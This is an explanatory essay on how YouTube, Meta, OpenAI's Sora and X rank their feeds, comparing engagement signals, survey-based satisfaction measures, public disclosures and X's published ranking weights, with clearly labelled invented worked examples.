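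YouTube added watch time to its recommendation signals in 2012, and views immediately dropped by 20%. A spokeswoman quoted by Fortune (2019) said that YouTube changed the system in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauges partly through viewer surveys. According to YouTube's 2021 blog post, *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and only time spent on videos they rate four or five counts as "valued watchtime". A model predicts the ratings that people have not given. YouTube keeps some real ratings out of the training data to check the model's predictions.

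Valued watch time is a hybrid, because a highly rated video counts for more the longer it is. YouTube has not published a formula for how it uses the measure in ranking, but a simple version would multiply expected viewing time by the chance of a good rating. Applied to the five invented clips from the comparison of time and value, with "worth my time" standing in for four or five stars, it gives a third order:

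| Clip | Expected time × chance of a good rating | Place by time | Place by value | Place by valued time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread-making lesson | 33.6 seconds | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Street argument | 13.8 seconds | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Friend's baby news | 10.8 seconds | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Celebrity rumour | 8.0 seconds | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Train strike notice | 6.4 seconds | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The bread lesson deserves its place. But the argument still ranks above the baby news because it is much longer, even though three out of four such viewers would not call it worthwhile. The notice about the trains is useful but comes last.

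### The Facebook Reels model

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a newer system for short video. In randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. Its engineers collect thousands of answers a day and weight them to correct for who saw the survey and who responded. They then reduce each answer to high or low and train a small model on the results, using the main ranking model's existing predictions and some new features of the user and the video as inputs. Meta describes the output as the probability that the user is satisfied with a video, although the survey asks about interests.

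Before this, Meta guessed people's interests from their behaviour using fixed rules. The survey answers showed how poor those guesses were:

| Test against real survey answers | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all guesses that were right) | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision (predicted matches that were real) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall (real matches that it found) | 45.4% | 66.1% |

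The new model is clearly better, but more than a third of the videos it identifies as a match are still not one.

Meta uses the model at two points in the ranking process. In the last stage, its prediction is an extra input to the value formula. Videos with a high predicted match get what Meta calls a "modest boost", and those with a low match move down. Meta also uses the model in retrieval, to revise its profile of each user's interests and to train some of the models that fetch videos. Otherwise, a niche video that the user would love might never reach the value formula.

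In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are relative changes, so a 40% share of high ratings would rise to 42.2%. Meta also reports better retention, without giving a figure.

### What does it mean that engagement rose too?

Meta's change improved both engagement and survey scores, which is good for users and for the company. The rise in engagement shows that the old formula had not maximised it. If it had, a better survey score would have had to come with lower engagement.

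A Meta result in which both survey ratings and engagement rose doesn't show which of the two Meta would choose if they conflicted. A platform is much more likely to release and publicise a change that raises both than one that raises ratings and lowers engagement, so published successes would tend to show both rising even if half of all survey-based changes hurt engagement. The two are also more likely to agree because the survey model's inputs include the main model's engagement predictions.

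The 5.2% gain is difficult to interpret. It is very large for a ranking change, whereas the survey model that Bakhshi and colleagues tested raised the like rate by 0.169%. Meta's post does not define "total user engagement" or specify which of the model's several uses the figure covers. It mentions higher rates of likes, shares and follows but gives no result for viewing time, so time spent on Reels could have risen or fallen during the test.

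Results from Instagram suggest that what users say they want may conflict with how long they watch. *CLEAR* (2026) compares recommended Reels that match users' declared interests with other recommended Reels. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the rest. Among those who used the recommendation feedback buttons, the ratio of positive to negative taps was more than twice as high for the matching videos. Yet people spent 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. Differences in length or topic could explain part of the gap, because the study compared videos that Instagram had already chosen to show. Still, a formula that gave enough weight to viewing time would rank the matching videos lower, even though users had asked for them and liked them more.

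The ratings measure how well a video matches a person's interests, which is narrower than "satisfaction". Someone can wish they hadn't watched a video about a celebrity feud even if it matched their interests very well. Because Meta trained the model to predict these ratings, higher ratings mainly confirm that it works as intended. A stronger test would ask a question that wasn't used in training, such as whether people regretted the session.

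### Do surveys improve retention?

Multiple platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their models of survey answers correlated with long-term retention. Other survey models did not, and the result depended on the survey's wording and on how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that there is evidence that using surveys in ranking helps retention, but say they know of no clear public evidence. The correlation alone does not show that ranking by survey answers improves retention, because people who enjoy an app may both rate its posts highly and come back often, whether or not the platform ranks by their ratings.

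Companies have since published a few experimental results. At TikTok, an improvement to the survey model raised long-term retention by 0.01%, but Yu and colleagues give no margin of error or duration for the test. In Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day experiment, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026, so the true effect could be close to zero. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish longer-run value to users. These results suggest that survey predictions don't drive people away, but the gains are tiny. It would take a published test lasting a year or more to show whether they grow.

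Bakhshi and colleagues' result for the interests question is compatible with Meta's claim that its Reels model improved retention. They measured whether one person's answer about one video helps predict whether that person will return, whereas Meta tested whether a feed with better-matched videos brings more people back. A single answer can be nearly useless for predicting a person's return even if many small improvements to a feed together increase retention.

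### How much do the answers count?

Platforms rarely disclose how much weight they give to surveys. Meta told users in *How AI Influences What You See on Facebook and Instagram* (2023) that some of its predictions come from survey feedback, but did not say how much those predictions count. In a September 2026 interview reported in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said that surveys help the company distinguish satisfaction from time spent. Asked which signal counts most, he said that the weighting differs between people and can change for the same person from moment to moment. For example, viewing time may matter more on a television and likes more on a phone.

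Surveys are poorly suited to deciding whether to release a ranking change, even if survey predictions have a large weight in the formula. Suppose half of all survey answers are positive and a proposed change would raise that to 50.5%. A standard test would need about 157,000 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Kuaishou's response rate, that means more than 1.5 billion views per group. Likes and viewing time give a clear result from far less data. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal Facebook document that described broader measures of user sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". A team can therefore include survey predictions in its formula and still decide almost every launch on engagement and sessions.

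The best available clue to a survey term's influence comes from experiments in which a platform adds the term for only some users. In Bakhshi and colleagues' experiment, likes and sessions barely changed, but reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%. TikTok's survey model cut reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. In both cases, the survey prediction seems to have mostly filtered out some of the posts people object to, while predicted engagement still largely determined the order of the rest.

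## What do platforms tell users and investors about their objectives?

Companies describe their feeds mainly to users, on explanatory pages, and to investors, when they report quarterly results. They usually accompany these results with a conference call in which executives take questions.

Users mostly learn about purposes and predictions. This table compares Meta's current page on Facebook's Feed with its pages on Instagram and with YouTube's 2021 blog post:

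| Description | Stated aim | Predictions | Weights | Launch metrics and team goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Feed | Posts "that you find valuable" | About three dozen, in three groups | Rough importance, and which predictions count against a post | None |
| Instagram Feed and Explore | "More value for you" (Feed) | Likes, saves and other engagement (Explore) | None | None |
| YouTube | Satisfaction, gauged partly by "valued watchtime" | Star ratings that viewers would give | None | None |

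European law requires platforms to describe the main criteria behind their recommendations, but they can do this without publishing any numbers. X has gone further by releasing ranking code. Facebook's description is by far the most detailed of the three above.

### Facebook's "relevance score"

Meta describes its ranking process in four steps. The system gathers recent posts from the user's friends, groups and followed pages, leaving out those flagged for breaking the rules. It then collects thousands of signals about the user, the post and its author, such as the user's number of friends and the phone's battery level. More than 100 models use these signals to make predictions. Finally, the system combines the predictions into a "relevance score" and sorts the posts by it, while limiting how many appear in a row from the same source.

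Meta says that posts its system predicts will be more valuable generally appear higher. It treats a mixture of predicted clicks and comments as value because, it argues, people tend to share, click on and spend time with things they find valuable. Meta accepts that no single prediction measures value perfectly, and says it combines many to make the app valuable to people in the long term as well as in the moment.

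The list of predictions has three groups, sorted by how well each prediction indicates value. Meta uses those in the first group most often to order posts. Some examples:

| Group | What the models predict |
|---|---|
| First | Whether the user will click or share; how long the user will watch a video; whether the user will spend time on the post or its comments; how many more comments the post will get if the user comments |
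| Second | Whether the user will like the post, comment on it or find it worth their time; whether the user will hide it or react angrily (both count against it) |
| Third | Whether the user will donate to a fundraiser or report the post (a report counts against it); how long the user will spend on a linked website |

Four of the 14 entries in the first group involve viewing time, while the prediction based on "worth your time" surveys is in the second group. Meta's summary of the four steps, higher up on the same page, gives comments, conversations and the survey as examples of predictions but does not mention viewing time. Someone who stops reading after the summary will probably overestimate the role of surveys and underestimate that of viewing time.

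Meta must also have a separate way of judging value, because it could not group predictions by how well they indicate value without something to compare them with, such as survey answers, return visits or staff opinions. Meta does not disclose what it uses. This is the most important omission on the page, because a feed tuned to match survey answers could look quite different from one tuned to bring people back.

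A few of the predictions have little to do with how much the viewer will enjoy the post. One is whether the user's response will encourage a page's owner to publish more. Another is how many likes the post will get if the user shares it. Suppose a user would enjoy two posts equally, but one comes from a small bakery that posts more when people comment. The bakery's post could rank higher because showing it may lead the bakery to post more. "Value for you" is a loose description of this, though the user may well benefit eventually.

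Meta adds that the importance of each prediction depends on the person and the post. For someone who never uses the Like button, for example, time spent reading may be a better guide. This could mean that Meta uses different weights for different people, or just that the same weights produce different results for different people, as happens with Instagram's prediction of likes.

The page focuses on posts from accounts the user is connected to. The system adds recommended posts from other accounts after calculating the relevance scores, and then adds ads, so the four steps do not explain how it chooses either. Meta also says it deliberately gives less detail about the signals it uses to detect harmful posts, because people could exploit them. That concern is reasonable and might extend to exact weights. It is a much weaker reason for withholding launch metrics, because a spammer would learn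 little of use from knowing that Meta releases a change only if it raises sessions.

### How viewing time became a signal

In June 2015, Facebook engineers Yu and Tas told users in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories* that News Feed would begin to consider how long they spent viewing each story.

The company had asked people about their feeds and learned that they often cared about stories they had not liked, shared or commented on. For example, someone might want to read about a serious news event without wanting to press Like. The company could use viewing time to detect this interest.

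Yu and Tas also warned against simply counting seconds, since a person may spend ten seconds on a story because they enjoy it or because their connection is slow. Facebook therefore looked for stories that held someone's attention for significantly longer than most of the others they saw.

In April 2016, Blank and Xu's *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* extended the idea to articles that people opened from the feed. Facebook would now predict how likely someone was to click on an article and then spend time reading it. It would exclude loading time and count reading time only "within a threshold" so that long articles did not gain an unfair advantage. If the threshold were, hypothetically, a 60-second cap, five minutes of reading would count the same as one. Blank and Xu again cited feedback from users, thousands of whom rated their feeds every day.

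Facebook's reasons in both posts are sensible, because a system that learns only from likes and comments will miss a lot of what people want to see, especially sad news. But Facebook did not disclose in either post how much weight viewing time would get or which test results had persuaded it to add this signal. It told publishers in both posts to expect little change in their traffic, so the initial effect was probably small.

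Facebook's stated purpose has hardly changed since 2015, when it was to show "the content that matters to you". Today it is to show posts that people find valuable. Over the same period, the ranking system went from relying mainly on likes, comments and shares to combining more than 100 models, many of which predict viewing time. The stated purpose fits both systems equally well, so users and investors can learn very little about either system from it.

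### What Meta tells investors

Meta presents time spent as one of the main results on its earnings calls. In the July call, *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li said that total time on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year, largely because of better recommendations in Feed and Reels. She also said that time spent on Facebook video had risen by 9% worldwide.

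Li also described the largest improvement Meta had ever made to Reels ranking in a single release. The new system bases its predictions on a longer record of each user's activity, and it raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. That is more than twice the 0.066% increase that led to the time-spent term being added to Instagram's formula. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, a 0.15% increase would mean five or six extra visits a year. If all of Instagram's 2 billion daily users opened it that often, there would be about 30 million extra visits a day.

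Li said the release did particularly well on time spent and reshares, which she called "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching", but she gave no figures for either. Her interpretation is much more confident than that of Yu and Tas, who thought a long view was ambiguous until Facebook had compared it with the person's other views. That comparison accounts for slow connections, but it cannot distinguish content that people value from content that merely makes them want more. The rise in sessions is better evidence of value, though habit could explain some of it.

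Meta told investors that its revenue depends on how engaging its apps are and how well it makes money from that engagement. Advertising in its apps brought in $59.4 billion of the quarter's $60.8 billion in revenue. The company showed 14% more ads than a year earlier, at an average price 12% higher, which together account for the 27% growth in ad revenue. Meta attributed the increase in ads partly to growth in engagement.

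The next quarter's call followed the same pattern. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that time per Instagram user reached a record high, and quotes Li as saying that "relevance launches" had increased time spent on Reels by more than 4%. She credited part of the increase to a model that ranks sequences of Reels together instead of judging each one separately, and part to "richer watch time signals". The sequence model sounds similar to the method that Srinivas and colleagues tested on Instagram.

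Facebook also uses "relevance" as the name of the score on its page for users, where it means value to the user. Li, however, measured the success of relevance launches by viewing time. On Meta's earlier *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also credited "higher quality and more relevant content" with increases in time spent of 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's text-based app.

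Meta even uses people's behaviour to judge the tools that let them state their preferences. On the July call, Li mentioned a page where Instagram users can describe in their own words what they want to see, and a similar Facebook feature called "Shape Your Feed". As evidence that the Facebook feature was working, she cited a retention rate of over 80% among people who had engaged with it, but she did not say whether they were happier with their feeds.

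Critics interpreted the July call very differently from Li. TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* described the ranking system as keeping people "hooked", and set Li's figures beside lawsuits in which US states accused Meta of making its apps addictive to young people. A 0.15% rise in sessions is compatible with both interpretations. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta agreed the following month to an $18 billion settlement with 48 states over the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health.

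### How both accounts can be true

Meta tells users that it ranks posts by their value and tells investors that ranking changes increased time spent. These statements are compatible because the first describes what the ranking score is supposed to represent, while the second describes what happened after Meta changed the system that produces it. People may well stay longer if Meta gets better at finding posts they value.

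Another, less reassuring reason the two statements are consistent is that Meta relies heavily on behaviour as evidence of value. It treats sharing a post as a sign that someone found it valuable on the page for users, and more resharing and viewing as a sign that the system is choosing better posts on the investor call. Almost any increase in use can therefore count as an increase in value.

Meta distinguishes between kinds of engagement. It predicts survey answers and treats angry reactions as a mark against a post. It also told investors that more detailed data helps its models learn "which engagements are more or less valuable to users". But it has not told users or investors how it decides which engagements are more valuable.

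Suppose Plaza, the invented app whose managers chose every weight to increase daily minutes, tests two changes to its ranking:

| Result of the test | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Sessions | +0.1% | +0.1% |
| Users who call their visit worthwhile | +0.8% | −0.8% |

Whether it released A or B, Plaza could tell users that the change makes the feed "more relevant", if it defines relevance by its own score, and tell investors that the change raised time spent by 1.2%. People outside the company would also need the survey result to tell which change it had released. It would be even more useful to know whether Plaza's rules would have allowed it to release B.

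Meta has published survey results for one ranking change, the Reels model trained on questions about people's interests, but it did so in a post for engineers. In prepared remarks in July, Li gave no survey result for the much-praised Reels release and did not say how long the test had lasted, how uncertain the 0.15% was or whether any guardrail measure had got worse.

The call doesn't make clear whether Meta released the change because it raised sessions. Executives choose which results to present, and they have good reason to pick those that investors associate with revenue. Even if Meta regularly made changes that made people happier but reduced their viewing time, it would be odd to announce them on an earnings call. The calls are therefore good evidence that ranking changes increase use and that Meta is pleased when they do, but weaker evidence about how it chooses between use and value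 when the two conflict. Neither the calls nor the pages for users reveal whether product teams have targets for time spent, a question that Meta's executives have had to answer under oath.

### OpenAI's promise about Sora

Meta's pages for users do not rule out time spent as an objective, but OpenAI ruled it out when it launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos. The company wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025), "We are not optimizing for time spent in feed", and said it had designed the app to maximise creation instead of consumption.

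The launch post also described some of the ranking. By default, the feed would strongly favour videos from people the user followed or interacted with, and videos the system expected to inspire the user to make their own. Users could give the feed instructions in ordinary language, and the app would ask them about their wellbeing from time to time.

OpenAI's promise covered only time in the feed, but Gizmodo pointed out that people who create videos are also spending time in the app. Someone who scrolled for five minutes and then made videos for 40 would have used the app for 45 minutes and been a success by OpenAI's standard. Making videos may be a better use of that time than watching them, but the promise did not rule out trying to increase total time in the app. OpenAI also did not disclose which measure it would use to decide whether to release a change, so it could have left time out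 of its formula and still, like Plaza, chosen the weights that kept people watching longest.

OpenAI had less reason than Meta to do this. Its launch post blamed many of the problems with other apps on how they make money, and said its only current plan for making money was to let people pay for extra videos when demand exceeded its computing capacity. Because the app had no advertising, an extra hour of scrolling earned OpenAI nothing directly. This made the promise more believable at launch, although OpenAI left itself free to change the business model if it did so openly.

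In *Sora 2*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a more demanding standard. His first principle was to optimise for long-term satisfaction. Most users, looking back over the previous six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they did not, OpenAI would make significant changes, and if it could not fix the problem, it would close the service.

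This is much more specific than promising "value", because a survey could show that the company had failed. But people would have to imagine six months without the app, which is hard to do accurately, and a survey of current users would leave out those who had disliked Sora and left. Since only a majority had to benefit, the app could also pass even if it made life worse for 49% of its users. Altman did not promise to publish the results.

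Altman also wrote that if users truly wanted to "doom scroll and be angry", Sora would help them do so. OpenAI wanted people to spend time in the app if they considered it well spent, and did not want to make that judgement for them.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (February 2026), a later description of the ranking system, does not repeat the sentence about time spent. Its stated aim is to favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling". The system might use signals such as views, likes, comments, remixes (videos that people make by altering someone else's), requests to see less of something and, unless the user objects, their ChatGPT history. Most of these are ordinary engagement signals. The page states that posts from a user's connections will rank above those from strangers, but it gives no weights or launch metrics. Overall, OpenAI disclosed about as much as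 Meta does for Instagram, but stated more clearly what it wanted to avoid.

Sora launched on September 30, 2025, and has been unavailable since April 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's notice on both pages. Even the first users reached the six months mentioned in the promise less than a month before the app became unavailable.

Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, reports that OpenAI shut Sora down in March because it used too much computing power, so Altman's test does not seem to have been the reason. The emphasis on creation may have increased its computing use, since generating a new video takes far more computing than replaying an existing one. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise reports that Sora was one of several "side projects" OpenAI cut that needed a lot of server capacity, and that the company plans to bring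 it back.

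## What does X's published ranking code reveal?

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code that ranks For You, the feed people see by default when they open the app, along with many of the numbers in its formula. Meta and YouTube describe their ranking systems to users but don't publish the numbers in their formulas. Outsiders can check which actions X predicts, how much each prediction adds to a post's score, and whether the formula contains anything like regret or satisfaction, but they can't see why X chose those numbers.

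### Four releases

Twitter first published ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights that the code left out in a readme, a text file that explains a piece of software. According to Solomon Messing of CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, this was probably the most important discovery about the ranking. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a guide to the 2023 code, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. Tweet Hunter's *Understanding the X Algorithm* gives weights of 75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with, −74 for a negative reaction such as a block or mute, and −369 for a report.

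The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned against assuming that this gave the posts two to four times the audience, because a post's reach depends on how users respond to it as well as on its score. Only Twitter could know the real effect, and only if it had run an A/B test. Twitter posted the code on the website GitHub, and a critic quoted by Fortune (2023) dismissed the whole release as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo".

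Amnesty International (2025) used X's published code in a technical assessment of the platform's algorithm, a year after racist riots in the UK during which false claims about an attacker's identity had spread on X. *Reference & Glossary*, a companion to the guide to the 2023 code, lists a further release in September 2025.

In January 2026 X published a different system, built around Phoenix, a transformer (the type of neural network used in language models) adapted from xAI's Grok. X said that Phoenix uses a user's past likes, replies and other actions to estimate the chance that the user will take each of 15 actions on a new post. X published the formula, a weighted sum of these estimates, but withheld the weights. Readers could therefore confirm that the system predicted replies but could not tell whether a reply counted for more than a like.

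Musk called the January release a victory for transparency and, as PPC Land reported, pledged to repeat it every four weeks. Researchers interviewed for Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) disagreed, and one of them, John Thickstun, called the code "redacted". Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, thought it less transparent than it looked. He said that earlier versions had revealed a preference for Musk's posts, while the new one left the selection to a transformer. If a trained model favours an author, the preference is spread across millions of learned numbers, and the code need not name the author.

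The May 2026 release let people run the system. According to X (2026), it included a program that retrieves and ranks posts from start to finish, and a small trained version of Phoenix to use with it. X also added the code for placing ads and for classifying posts as spam or rule-breaking, but still left out the weights.

X published them on August 13, 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, reports that this release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger. The release included the filters that hide posts. It also included the code that X uses to train and run the full Phoenix model, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

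| Release | What X added | What outsiders could newly check |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the old system, with weights in a separate file | The formula and weights at that time |
| January 2026 | The new transformer-based ranker, without weights | Which actions it predicts |
| May 2026 | A runnable version with a small trained model | How retrieval and ranking fit together |
| August 2026 | Weights, filters and training code | How predictions become a score, and what happens to the score afterwards |

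### The August weights

Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, compiled the fullest list. Antipov's figures agree with it wherever the two overlap.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sending the post by direct message | 5 each |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing by other means | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
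| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking on the post | 0.4 |
| Opening a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 each |
| Viewing the post | 0.004 per second |
| Visiting the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X's ranking formula multiplies the weight for each action by the probability that one particular viewer will take that action. It does not count the likes or reports a post has already received. Some readers divided the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5) and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct them.

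Suppose the system is choosing between two posts for one viewer. All the predictions here are invented, but the weights are X's:

| Predicted action | Weight | Map of road closures | Insult aimed at a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 6% → 0.030 | 8% → 0.040 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.4% → 0.020 | 2% → 0.100 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% → 0.010 | 1.2% → 0.012 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.2% → 0.040 | 0.05% → 0.010 |
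| Viewing time | 0.004 per second | 12 seconds → 0.048 | 10 seconds → 0.040 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% → −0.022 | 0.15% → −0.065 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% → −0.002 | 0.02% → −0.047 |
| **Score** | | **0.124** | **0.090** |

The map ranks higher, although the insult would have led by 0.202 to 0.148 without the two negative terms. This viewer has only a one in 5,000 chance of reporting the insult, but at a weight of −234, that chance lowers the post's score by 0.047 points, slightly more than the 8% chance of a like adds. If a report's weight were just the negative of a like's, it would subtract 0.0001 points from the insult's score and make no practical difference to the feed.

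Reports need a large weight because they are rare. According to X's comment, the average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of the probability of a like. The report weight is 468 times as large as the like weight, so on average the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

The figure of 468 is correct when used to compare changes in probability. If the chance that a viewer will report a post rises by 0.1 percentage points, the chance that they will like it has to rise by 46.8 points to offset it. This is why a post that a viewer seems even slightly likely to report will do badly in that viewer's feed.

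A real report can still affect what other people see. Antipov explains that it mainly influences recommendations to people who behave like the person who reported the post, and that the ranking system uses negative reactions only from people who saw the post in their home feed. Coordinated reports from a group that shares a link to the post in a chat should therefore have less effect. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code, cautions that such reports could still affect a post through moderation or other systems outside the formula.

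The large positive weights can be misread in the same way. Foreground Digital points to another comment in the code, which explains that each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how often people take it. Truman Dickerson of Business Insider, whose analysis Social Media Today summarised, concluded that the algorithm focuses primarily on driving shares, because a copied link has a weight of 20, 40 times that of a like. But the weight might be high mostly because few people copy links. In the example, copied links add less to the map's score than viewing time does. Outsiders can't work out how much of the 20 is due to rarity without knowing the average probability of a copied link.

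### How much does viewing time count?

Predicted viewing time has the smallest non-zero weight on the list, at 0.004 per second. The model would have to predict 125 seconds of viewing to add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. A separate prediction of whether the viewer will pause on the post at all has a weight of zero.

However, no post is certain to be liked. The map's 6% chance of a like adds 0.030 points to its score, the same as 7.5 seconds of expected viewing. The map's expected viewing time is 12 seconds, which makes viewing time the largest single term in its score. If real predictions resemble these, viewing time is an important part of X's formula. X's real averages could be quite different, and according to the walkthrough, the scale of the model's outputs also affects how much viewing time contributes.

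For the 2023 formula, Tweet Hunter lists a weight of 10, twenty times the weight of a like, for the chance that someone would open a post's conversation and stay at least two minutes. The 2026 formula instead gives some credit for every second spent on any post.

### What happens after the sum

X adjusts the score before it builds the feed. The walkthrough describes these steps in detail:

- If a post's negative terms outweigh its positive ones, X compresses the score into a narrow band just above zero, below every other post.
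- X can move one new post by a small account up to around the 15th or 16th place, to find out whether people like it.
- An author's best post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow.
- X then rearranges the list so that similar posts don't crowd together. After that it inserts ads, and it may move posts again to keep ads away from unsuitable content.

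These steps can matter as much as the weights. If the map comes from a stranger, its score falls from 0.124 to 0.093, just above the insult's 0.090.

Readers can also use the code to check X's July 2026 announcement that it was giving priority to posts from mutual followers, meaning two people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, reported that the change would help people see more updates from profiles they follow. The rule in the August code is narrower. It raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers and changes nothing else. If the viewer and the person who posted the insult follow each other, the post's 2% chance of a reply now adds 0.400 to its score instead of 0.100. This raises its score to 0.390, well above the map's.

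The same rule gives almost no boost to a friend's holiday photo that the viewer would enjoy but not reply to. "We show you more from your friends" would therefore be a loose description of the change, which shows people more of the friends' posts they are likely to reply to.

### Where are the "unregretted user-seconds"?

Musk has repeatedly described X's goal as maximising "unregretted user-seconds", meaning the time people spend on X without later wishing they hadn't. This is a better target than time spent because, for the very moreish feed in the earlier two-selves example, it would count only the ten clips the user wanted, not the four extra ones.

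A higher score on this measure doesn't always mean more value for the user. The padded feed described earlier had 20 clips that were each only just worth watching. The user had no particular reason to regret any of them, so that feed would score twice as high as one with ten better clips, even though the user benefited less.

To rank posts by unregretted seconds, X could multiply the time a viewer is expected to spend on each post by the chance that they won't regret it. YouTube's valued watch time is similar but uses star ratings instead of regret. X's formula includes the seconds, but the August list has no term for regret, satisfaction or any other survey answer. Ten seconds spent on the insult therefore add 0.040 points whether or not the viewer regrets reading it.

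The closest substitutes are the predictions of "not interested", mutes, blocks and reports, which do identify some unwelcome posts. But people take these actions when a post annoys them enough to act. Someone who spends an hour reading arguments and later regrets it may have replied several times without tapping any of these buttons. X would then have recorded the viewing and the replies, but no negative feedback.

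X may still measure regret elsewhere. According to the walkthrough, the code reserves the 12th place in the feed for an occasional survey. X could use the answers to choose its weights or to decide which ranking changes to release. Musk's description could then be accurate about how X decides what to release, even though regret does not appear in the formula. The code can also withhold some posts from some viewers as part of an experiment, so X evidently designed it to allow testing. But nobody can tell from the weights whether X chose them to reduce regret, increase daily users or satisfy its owner.

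### How the weights had moved by December

X has changed its weights since August. A user named Peter Mick, who reads each release with help from the AI model Claude, described the early December version in Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. These figures are one person's reading of the code:

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click | 0.4 | 0.274 |
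| Click followed by a stay of ten seconds or more | not listed | 0.385 extra |
| Copied link | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The changes to click weights look like a move against clickbait. In August a click counted for 0.4 however quickly the person left. In December a click followed by an immediate exit counted for 0.274, and one followed by a stay of at least ten seconds counted for 0.659. The change also gave viewing time another way to affect the score.

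X changed the weight for "not interested" four times, to −47.52 in late September, −52.272 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and −55.72 in December. The first two changes each increased the penalty by exactly 10%, and the last increased it by almost exactly 5%. These round steps suggest that engineers were trying a slightly larger penalty, checking the results and trying again. Knowing which results they checked would reveal more about X's objective than the weights do.

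Mick presents the latest change as a heavier penalty for "not interested" taps. The penalty is heavier relative to replies between mutual followers or copied links, but it has become lighter relative to likes since August because the like weight rose faster. A "not interested" tap had 86 times the weight of a like in August and 79 times in December. The well-known ratio of 468 between the weights of a report and a like has likewise fallen to about 331, although X never changed the report weight.

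Even this comparison could mislead. If X retrained Phoenix and the new version predicted fewer likes, engineers might raise the like weight to keep predicted likes as influential as before. An outsider who sees only the weights could not tell this adjustment from a decision to value likes more.

Musk's announcements raise the same difficulty. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two changes he had announced and contrasted them with relying primarily on signals such as likes, reposts and replies. Yet the weight on likes was higher in December than in August. The announcement could still be true, because the changes may have affected how X finds posts or predicts reactions.

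Some parts of the code are switched off. Mick found a rule that would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they had an unusually high ratio of reposts to likes, a pattern X labels "negativity". The code also includes a prediction of whether someone will finish a video, but its weight is zero. Turning on the negativity rule could change the feed considerably, but in December its presence showed only that X had considered it.

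X labels posts that seem to push people into replying, sharing or clicking. According to X's own description, predicted replies to a post with the reply label "are not counted". Mick could not tell whether this feature was on, because all the code that fetches the labels is active but the final switch is not public. Mick thinks X has probably turned it on, since X would otherwise have no reason to look up labels for 200 posts each time it builds a feed.

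### Does published code amount to transparency?

X's stated reason for the August release concerned authors more than readers. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company wanted people to be able to check whether it was restricting the audience for their posts, whether it treated everyone fairly, and why a given post appeared in their feed. The code is most useful for answering questions about rules, such as whether X penalises posts from strangers, and much less useful for explaining why one person's feed contains a particular post.

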